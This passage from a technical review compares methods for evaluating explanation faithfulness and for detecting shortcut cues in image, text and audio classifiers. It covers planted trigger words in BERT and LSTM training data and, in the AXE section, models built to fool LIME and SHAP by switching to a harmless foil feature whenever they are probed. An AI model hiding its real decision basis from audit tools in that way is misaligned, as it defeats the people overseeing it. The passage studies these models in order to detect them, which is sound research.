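On the five rules with several objects, the best methods barely reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell well short. Only a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded in every bucket of any of these rules, and it did so only for the rule that requires both boxes. This success is modest because only buckets with both relevant and irrelevant objects count, and this rule has two (both boxes with an A, and both boxes with a B). When the researchers used IoU instead, no method passed on any of these rules.

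These failures would mislead someone checking whether a network relies on a shortcut. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule. In some images, the large box falsely appeared to be the most important object even though the network ignored it. Results got worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. Every method then scored far below 0.5 in some buckets, even when a single object determined the network's output.

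However, the reference is debatable for some of the conditional buckets. Under the conditional rule above, an image with a small box and an A gives 0. SMERF's reference gives all the credit to the small box because the rule checks that box first, but removing either the box or the letter leaves the output at 0. Another network could produce the same outputs by checking the letter first. For an A, it would output 1 only if both boxes are present, and for a B, it would output 0 only if the small box appears without the large one. Testing the outputs can't distinguish these two networks, so an explanation that credits the letter is not clearly wrong. The rule that requires both boxes doesn't have this problem, since removing either box changes the output.

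### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) designed a similar test for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They were partly motivated by an earlier finding that film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A "3" is uninformative on its own, so an explanation has to pick out several words to expose this shortcut.

They took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and enlarged each by 20% with copies of its own texts. In the copies, they inserted special words that occur nowhere else and set the label to match. A classifier trained on the result has to learn both the real task and the planted cue. They used three types of cue:

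- Single token. One word determines the label.
- Token in context. A word determines the label only if a particular second word is also present.
- Ordered pair. Two words appear together, and their order determines the label.

For two-word cues, they also added one of the words to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither word alone would be a reliable cue.

The trained classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that all contained the cue. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so no other words there could have predicted the label. This is strong evidence that the classifiers used the cue, but slightly weaker evidence that they needed both words of a pair, because a classifier that noticed only which of the two words came first would also score 100%. The ordinary texts with a single special word should have discouraged this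 in training, but the accuracy checks don't test for it.

The main metric is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of words in the cue:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,\text{top-}k(x) \cap \text{cue}(x)\,|}{k}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test texts and top-$k(x)$ contains the $k$ words the explanation ranks highest. The second metric, mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find every word of the cue. The table gives precision on short film reviews for two classifiers, BERT and an LSTM (an older design that reads a text word by word).

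| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

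The top two rows use the same gradients. A classifier represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the gradient has one component for each number, so researchers have to combine the components into one score per word. Taking the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of squares) loses the sign, which is why some researchers had considered it unsuitable. Taking the mean keeps the sign but lets positive and negative components cancel out. For example, a gradient with components 3 and −3 has a mean of zero but a length of about 4.2.

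For BERT, the supposedly inferior length found the planted words best, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of cue and dataset. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the mean, found single-word shortcuts in the same film reviews only 12–13% of the time.

No configuration was best everywhere. Gradient times input found all the single-word cues in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the context cue in longer reviews. The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With BERT and single-word cues in the short reviews, it was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros and 0.71 with BERT's mask symbol. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may not mean much. But the large ones suggest that Zhou and colleagues' advice to test a method first should extend to its exact configuration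 and the type of model.

### Tests that consult only the model

Nobody knows in advance what a model trained on ordinary data relies on, so evaluators often test an explanation by removing the features it highlights and recording how the output changes. Comprehensiveness measures the drop in the model's score after removing the highlighted features, and sufficiency measures the drop after removing everything else. Muscato and colleagues used both tests in their work on hate speech. Deletion tests remove features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and measure how quickly the score falls. Insertion tests start from an empty or blurred input and add the features in the same order.

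None of these scores depends on human expectations. In the earlier corner-patch example, a deletion test ranks the faithful map above the false one, whereas every overlap metric ranked the false one higher. This is a big advantage when looking for spurious cues, but removal tests also have faults.

### When either feature is enough

Suppose a model answers yes if an image contains either an object or a tag. Its score is 0.95 if at least one of them is present and 0.05 if neither is. For an image that contains both, four possible explanations score as follows:

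| Highlighted features | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0 | 0 |
| Tag | 0 | 0 |
| Object and tag | 0.90 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0.90 |

Removing only the tag does not change the model's prediction, because the object is still there. Comprehensiveness therefore gives the tag the same score as the irrelevant background. Sufficiency gives a perfect score to an explanation that highlights only the object, which would hide the model's reliance on the tag. Both tests are needed to identify the correct explanation.

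The model is still flawed, because an image with a tag and no object gets a yes. An explanation method that removes one feature at a time would miss this and give both features zero. Shapley values do better, giving each feature 0.45, the average of the 0.90 it adds to the score when it comes first and the zero it adds when it comes second.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) planted rules of this type in tests of five language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text. The rules combined trigger words in several logical ways, including cases where either of two words was enough. In those cases, one trigger already brings the model's probability close to 1, so adding the other hardly changes it. If the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, however, the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, double from 4.6 to 9.2,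 which is much easier to detect. SHAP recovered the interaction between the two triggers in 89.3–100% of the either-or cases when computed from log-odds, compared with 57.1–82.1% when computed from probabilities. Using log-odds helps when more evidence still raises a score that is already near 1. It wouldn't help with the example above, where the score is exactly 0.95 with one feature or both.

### Removing evidence and retraining

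A drop in the score may also come from the removal itself. An X-ray with a grey rectangle over one lung looks like nothing in the training data, and the model might respond to the rectangle instead of the missing lung. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain, or ROAR. The evaluator removes the pixels that the explanations score highest from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on such images, they are no longer unfamiliar to it. A large fall in accuracy is supposed to mean that the explanations identified the important pixels.

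But the retrained model is a different model, and it can learn to use whatever evidence is left. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and a tag that always matches the label. A network can also recognise the class from the object alone 97% of the time. The original network relies only on the tag.

| Explanation | Evidence left after removal | Accuracy after retraining | Fall in accuracy |
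|---|---|---|---|
| Tag (true) | Object | 97% | 3 points |
| Object (false) | Tag | 100% | None |
| Object and tag (false) | Neither | 50% | 50 points |

Removing the features that the true explanation highlights causes a fall of only 3 points, because the retrained network uses the object instead. An evaluator would reject this explanation in favour of the one that highlights both, although the original network ignored the object. Retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the data, so it favours explanations that highlight every feature that predicts the label.

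Cai, Ardoin and colleagues make this objection and another in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Attribution scores can be negative, for example when part of a picture of a kite is stronger evidence for some other class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so these parts remain and can still show the kite's outline. The new network learns to recognise the outline and stays accurate. When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels in three small image datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random removal.

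They propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. The better the explanation, the more accurate the retrained network should be. In the example above, keeping only the tag gives 100% accuracy, so this test does not reject the true explanation. But keeping only the object gives 97%, so the false explanation does almost as well.

Retraining only the original network's last layer may partly solve this. That layer turns the features computed by the earlier layers into a class. If the earlier layers never learned to detect the object, the last layer can't use it, and the false explanation should fail. But they might have learned to detect it even if the original last layer gave it no weight. Retraining only the last layer is about 100 times faster than full retraining, because it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time.

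The evidence that these tests are better is less convincing than the argument for them. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to be the best of the three methods on theoretical grounds. It came first in their tests on all three datasets, and they count this in the tests' favour. But the datasets had no planted cue, so only that expectation indicates which explanations were accurate.

The expectation also failed in a larger experiment with a vision transformer, where integrated gradients did hardly better than random. One possible reason is that effects can cancel when two features interact. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns zero to both features because $x_1 = x_2$ everywhere on the straight line between the two points. But changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 raises the output from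 0 to 1.

### Replies to the problem of unnatural inputs

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE, a test for tabular data that is meant to avoid unnatural inputs without retraining the model, by never altering an input. AXE takes the few features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the real examples most similar to the input on those features alone. The explanation scores high if the model's outputs for these neighbours usually match its output for the input.

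Rawal and colleagues tried AXE on models built to deceive explanation methods. One of these models decides loan applications by sex, but when it receives the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate, it switches to a harmless "foil" feature, so the explanation names the foil. A good evaluation should score an explanation that names the protected attribute above one that names a foil. AXE did this for all ten deceptive models. A test that perturbs the highlighted features and checks for a large change in the output failed for three models, and one that perturbs the other features and checks for a small change failed for seven. Rawal and colleagues argue that these two tests share the weakness of LIME and SHAP because they also depend on how the model treats artificial inputs.

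AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model relies on it. In this experiment the protected attributes predicted the outputs with an accuracy of at least 0.955, and the foils with at most 0.77, so the two were easy to separate. A spurious cue is harder to separate from the features the model uses, because it correlates with the label by definition. If 95% of pneumonia X-rays and 5% of healthy ones carry a tag, the tag will also predict the output of an accurate detector that uses only the lungs. AXE would then give a high score to an explanation that wrongly attributes the output to the tag, so although it is useful against deliberate deception, it protects poorly against false alarms.

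Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, examined what happens inside a network during an insertion test. They searched directly for the heatmap with the highest possible insertion score, and the resulting maps were fragmented and noisy but scored higher than those of any established method. They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the prediction for the unaltered image, one by one, until the predicted class had lost half its probability. With these channels off, the optimised maps still kept about 80% of their insertion scores. The chosen pixels could produce the right output, but mostly through channels other than those the network had used for the original image.

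This matters for models that can use several features, since they can reach the same answer in more than one way. Zhang and McMillan conclude that a high insertion score is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The maps came from a search designed to maximise the score, so this weakness may affect ordinary attribution methods much less.

### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, addresses the problem of unnatural inputs by including birds with missing parts in the training images. The birds are computer-generated from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines which of 50 classes a bird belongs to. Because the network has been trained on birds with missing parts, an evaluator can remove a bird's wings, fill in the background behind them, and use the fall in the output as the true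 importance of the wings.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design to three other kinds of data in September 2026. They made black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, then converted each silhouette into a time series by recording the distance from its centre to its outline, point by point. Their tabular data has three features with 101 possible values each, and the intervention lowers one feature by one step. They could use a time-series classifier with an F1 score of only 0.63 because the reference always comes from the trained model's behaviour.

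They tested nine methods, but not every method on every kind of data. The less familiar ones include RISE, which hides random parts of the input, LORE, which fits simple rules around the input, and two versions of T-SHAP, an adaptation of SHAP for time series. The table shows how much each explanation overlaps with the reference distribution of importance, where 1 means the two are identical.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
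|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | |
| T-SHAP, regions | | 0.386 | |
| T-SHAP, windows | | 0.424 | |
| LORE | | | 0.784 |

No method did well throughout. KernelSHAP's near-zero result on time series may be partly due to its settings, which treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. On the silhouettes, another metric, which measures how well an explanation separates important from unimportant places, almost reversed the ranking. LIME did best with 0.932, while the gradient scored 0.500, no better than chance. LIME's patches separate the bird from the background, but LIME doesn't assign credit correctly among the parts of the bird.

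The gradient's near-perfect score on tables is unsurprising, because the reference measures the effect of changing one feature by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the same calculation as a gradient. The methods that compare the input with a baseline of zero describe a much larger change, so their lower scores don't show that they describe that change incorrectly.

All three references also change one component at a time. If a network could recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing either one alone would leave the output unchanged, so both would get a true importance of zero. An explanation that correctly divided the credit between them would then score worse. This design works best for models in which each part contributes separately.

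### Why the criteria disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5. Faithfulness tests, which could help choose between the methods, also disagree with each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) try to explain why the tests disagree in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

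They built a model with four features and chose an input that it scores at 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's attribution and the fall in the score when that feature is removed. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, an explanation's highlighted features are the two with the highest attributions.

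| Attributions | Highlighted features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks first on each test. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it comes last on the other two tests. This is because the features interact, so removing or keeping two of them has effects that removing one at a time doesn't show. Features 1 and 2 have the largest individual effects, but a model that receives only those two scores 1.

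Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. All eight check an explanation against the model's behaviour, and each correctly computes a different quantity. They disagree because a highlighted region has no fixed meaning. One reader may take it to mean that the model's answer depends on the region, which comprehensiveness tests. Another may take it to mean that the region alone would be enough to produce the answer, which sufficiency tests.

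The right test for a spurious cue depends on how the model combines the cue with the true signal. If a pneumonia detector gives a high score only when an image shows both cloudy lungs and a tag, removing the tag lowers the score sharply, but the tag alone doesn't raise it. Comprehensiveness therefore reveals the flaw, while sufficiency doesn't. If either feature is enough for a high score, only sufficiency reveals the flaw, because removing the tag changes little when the lungs are cloudy. An auditor rarely knows beforehand how a model combines features, so should run both tests on any suspected cue.

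Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation's purpose should determine which reading applies, using American credit decisions as an example. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among the factors, then naming the factors with the largest shares.

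Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. If the credit-use figure is wrong, correcting it alone would remove the full 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

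Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would fix this notice but fail in the either-or case. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both situations. They ask lenders and auditors to state which comparisons they chose and to justify them by the notice's purpose.

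## Finding a cue nobody has named, without false alarms

An auditor can run a comprehensiveness or sufficiency test on a hospital tag only after suspecting the tag. The researchers who planted swatches, watermarks and special words knew where the cues were and scored explanations by whether they highlighted them. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder task of noticing a cue that nobody has pointed out. In their example, an engineer receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a tag in the X-rays. The engineer needs explanations that look suspicious when a network is flawed and unremarkable when it is sound.

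### The spurious score and the three measures

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate a child's age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten dog breeds. To make a flawed network, they planted a cue in the training images of only one class. For hand X-rays, this class was "pre-puberty", and the cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of stripes, or a blurred background.

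They then checked that the network relied on the cue. They took images that did not contain the cue and that the network did not already assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the answer switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, $x_{+c}$ is the same image with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If adding the tag changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of 100 X-rays, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network flawed if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. This gave them matched pairs of networks, trained alike except that one relies on the planted cue.

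The score is good evidence of reliance because only the cue changes. However, the thresholds leave out networks that rely moderately on a cue, and a "sound" network could still rely on a cue nobody planted.

The researchers compared the networks' saliency maps in several ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Images used | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Flawed network's map with a reference map of the cue | With the cue | High |
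| Unknown cue ("cause for concern") | Flawed network's map with sound network's map | Without the cue | Low |
| False alarm | Flawed network's map with sound network's map | With the cue | Low |
| False alarm, against the reference | Sound network's map with the reference map of the cue | With the cue | Low |

The reference map puts all the importance on the cue. To compare two maps, the researchers used structural similarity, which combines brightness, contrast and local pattern into a score that is 1 for identical images. They counted scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

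### Results for the tag and the blur

The table gives the similarities for hand X-rays with the tag as the planted cue.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the reference | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

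The flawed networks' maps resembled the correct map fairly well, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81. The sound networks ignored the tag, but their maps also resembled the correct map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation had the best known-cue score and the worst false-alarm scores, so an evaluator who tested only flawed networks would have chosen the method most likely to mislead an auditor about a sound network.

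The results for dog breeds were worse. With plain gradients, the sound networks' maps resembled the tag reference more closely (0.76) than the flawed networks' maps did (0.71). With the other three methods, the flawed networks' maps resembled it more closely, but by at most 0.07.

These numbers are average similarities, so a value of 0.56 does not mean 56% of sound networks would raise a false alarm. The reference may also be too strict, because a flawed network might still use the hand when both the hand and the tag point to "pre-puberty". Zhou and colleagues also said the background masks in the birds-and-dogs experiment might be too strict.

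All four methods missed the blurred background. For hand X-rays, the similarity between the flawed networks' maps and the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.21, and no method exceeded 0.35 on any task. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that no attribution method reliably detected faint cues.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce maps. Concept scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when these were among the concepts tested, but missed reliance on the blur even when it was included. The scores raised no false alarms for the sound networks. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between flawed and sound networks. That is weak evidence that no difference exists, but it is the expected result when the tag is not among the concepts tested. One existing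 method proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence methods, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, had a similar limitation. If the auditor chose a test image with a tag, the top-ranked training images for a flawed network tended to have tags too. But a common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share rose for flawed networks because only one class had the tag, so an auditor who relied on it would have become more confident in a flawed network.

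### What the unknown-cue measure can show

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from the unknown-cue measure that attribution methods do not reveal a tag or stripes that the auditor doesn't know about, but their numbers don't clearly support this. A high value on this measure is bad because it means that the flawed network's map looks like the sound network's. Guided backpropagation had high values, from 0.64 to 0.75 across the three tasks. The other three methods had values between 0.32 and 0.42, which are weak or barely above weak on the researchers' scale, so their maps of flawed and sound networks looked rather different.

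This difference doesn't show that the methods work, either. Two networks can produce different maps just because their training started from different random parameters. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured this on two chest X-ray datasets. They trained the same type of network twice on the same data, with no planted cue, and compared the maps. The similarity was below 0.5 on both datasets for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on the other.

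So a similarity of 0.39 between a flawed and a sound network could be ordinary. To interpret it, an evaluator would need the similarity between two sound networks trained on the same task. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, so they could have calculated this baseline, but they don't report it. Without it, the unknown-cue values neither support nor refute their conclusion.

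Another problem is that the measure uses only images without the cue. On these images, a faithful map of a flawed network may look normal, as with Lapuschkin and colleagues' untagged horse pictures. An auditor who sees only these maps will probably miss the flaw because of the choice of images, not because of the explanation method.

An auditor who checks a random sample of images is more likely to miss a rare cue than a common one. If a cue appears on a fifth of images, as the source tag roughly did on the horse pictures, the chance that ten randomly chosen images all lack it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If it appears on 1%, that chance is about 90%, and the auditor would need about 300 images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor must also explain the right output. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class associated with the cue, but an auditor who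 doesn't know the cue can't easily tell which class that is.

### A classifier in place of the auditor

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain information about unknown cues even when the earlier measures don't show it. They first tested the measures on artificial explanations. An "ideal" heatmap highlighted the planted stripe for a flawed network and the object for a sound one, while a "random" heatmap was pure noise. The unknown-cue measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the random ones. Even the known-cue measure was 0.965 for the random heatmaps, compared with 1.000 for the ideal ones.

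Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity close to zero for two random images, so the scale evidently depends on the kind of image and probably on the settings of the similarity score. Fixed labels such as "weak" and "moderate" are therefore hard to apply across experiments.

Cardozo and colleagues propose asking whether a classifier can tell from an explanation that a network is flawed:

1. Train 100 flawed and 100 sound networks for each cue, on simple computer-generated images of shapes.
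2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labelled "flawed" or "sound".
3. Train a classifier to predict this label from the explanation.
4. Measure its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, which it has never seen.

The accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. Ideal heatmaps scored 0.823, noisy ones 0.702 and random ones 0.512, while guessing would give 0.5. The ideal heatmaps scored below 1 because they were the same for flawed and sound networks on images from other classes without the stripe.

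The table gives scores for real explanation methods on two image datasets. Integrated gradients produces the heatmaps, and a separate method extracts the concepts from the network's internal activity.

| Dataset and cue | Heatmap | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 |
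| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier identified flawed networks almost perfectly from heatmaps, even when the image didn't contain the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say these heatmaps show no obvious sign a person could use, and conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about a flaw in a form people can't see.

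This counters the claim that the information is missing, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to find the tag. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled, all with the same cue and training procedure. The engineer has one network and no labels, and couldn't train 100 networks that rely on the tag without already knowing about it.

A high score also doesn't require a faithful explanation. Suppose a method highlighted the bottom right corner for every flawed network and the bottom left corner for every sound one. The classifier would be right every time, even though neither corner affected the networks' answers. The near-perfect scores on unrelated images could have a similar source, such as gradients that generally differ in size between networks that had an easy cue to learn and networks that did not.

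A high faithfulness score also does not guarantee that an explanation method will reveal a flaw. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) ranks hate-speech classifiers by how much importance their explanations give to words for social groups. It then compares this ranking with how much each classifier's predictions change when one group's name replaces another's. For racial bias, explanation methods that did better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures of faithfulness, were not consistently better at ranking the classifiers. Methods that average the components of a word's gradient sometimes scored higher on faithfulness than methods that use the gradient's length, but they were consistently worse at identifying bias. Bastings and colleagues had also found the length more reliable than the average for locating planted words in BERT.

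### Automated searches that name the cue

Two systems from 2026 are designed to describe the unknown cue in words so that a person can judge it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, explain a classifier's output on many sound clips by masking short segments of each clip and recording how the output changes. They keep the most important tenth of each clip, and six audio-language models describe it. A language model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of the same class, and the system keeps those that at least three of the six models support.

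The researchers tested this on five pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips where the target sound always came with the second sound, and another on clips without the second sound. Four of the five classifiers trained on paired sounds did significantly worse when the second sound was absent, so they counted those four as having learned the shortcut.

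| Target and second sound | Shortcut learned | Main descriptions from the paired classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | Yes | Laughter, applause |
| Car and male speech | Yes | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | Yes | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | Yes | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | No | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

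The system clearly named three of the four shortcuts and described the fourth, wind, only vaguely as "continuous sound". It never named the second sound for a classifier trained without it, or the clock for the dog classifier that had not learned to use it.

This is a better record on false alarms than the saliency maps had, but it covers only the five planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the system also produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to a misheard burst of clapping. They describe the other two as possible shortcuts already in the data, and say the beep may come from music cut off abruptly. They did not test whether the classifier relied on either, so an auditor could not tell which entries on the list were false alarms.

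The evidence for the bird shortcut is also less clear than for the others. The clips with and without wind are different recordings, and even the classifier trained without wind did better on the windy ones (0.845 against 0.762, averaging its success on birds and on other sounds). Some of the paired classifier's larger gap, 0.889 against 0.713, may therefore not come from relying on wind.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts in text classifiers without using attribution. A language model reads batches of training texts, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns as short programs that return true or false. The system keeps a pattern if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then tests in two steps whether the classifier relies on the pattern. First, it checks whether the classifier still favours the associated label on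 texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Second, a language model edits the pattern out of each text while keeping the meaning, and the system measures how far the probability of the associated label falls.

The editing step matters because a pattern in the data may have no effect on the model. In MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but a classifier trained on MNLI may not use the word. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related model, on only six. RoBERTa did not rely on the patterns for "contradiction" that BERT used. On film-review sentiment, the system found patterns in the data but none that the classifier relied on.

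Retraining the sentiment classifier to ignore those patterns did not improve it, which supports the negative result. But the system can only rule out patterns that the language model proposed and could write as a short program, so the classifier could still rely on something else.

### What people conclude from explanations

Most audits still end with a person looking at explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this kind of inspection only with a flawed classifier. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

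The median ratings for the classifier without defects were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a classifier that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants who saw the background-reliant classifier said that the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected classifiers with other defects, such as wrongly labelled training data, more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. A model that relies on a spurious cue often makes correct predictions, so judging it by its predictions fails to expose the flaw that the maps are supposed to reveal.

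The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound, not told | Flawed, not told | Sound, told | Flawed, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
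| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with concept scores rejected the flawed model. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated it one point lower than the sound model, while those without explanations rated both the same. The explanations seem to have caused some doubt about the flawed model, but not enough for participants to reject it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for uninformed participants, which is true if working means getting people to reject the model.

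Whether people recommend a model may also be a poor measure of what they notice about it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, report that participants in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked people directly which features mattered. Their images show two species of abstract animal built from blocks. The position of the legs defines the species, but the researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with it. After excluding unusable responses, they had 192 participants, who marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network.

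| What participants saw | All attributes | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by the network's output | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

A counterfactual image shows how an animal would have to change for the network to give a different answer. These images helped people find the colour cue, but they also caused more false alarms about the background. The generated images changed the background slightly, by about a tenth as much as the colour, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorting the images, and the concepts did worse than guessing. This task was still easier than finding an unnamed cue, because participants chose from a list that included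 the right answers.

People also struggle when an explanation is entirely correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on a peak or valley hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that peak or valley, depending on how far the researchers had shifted it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new lines.

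| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy | Named the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

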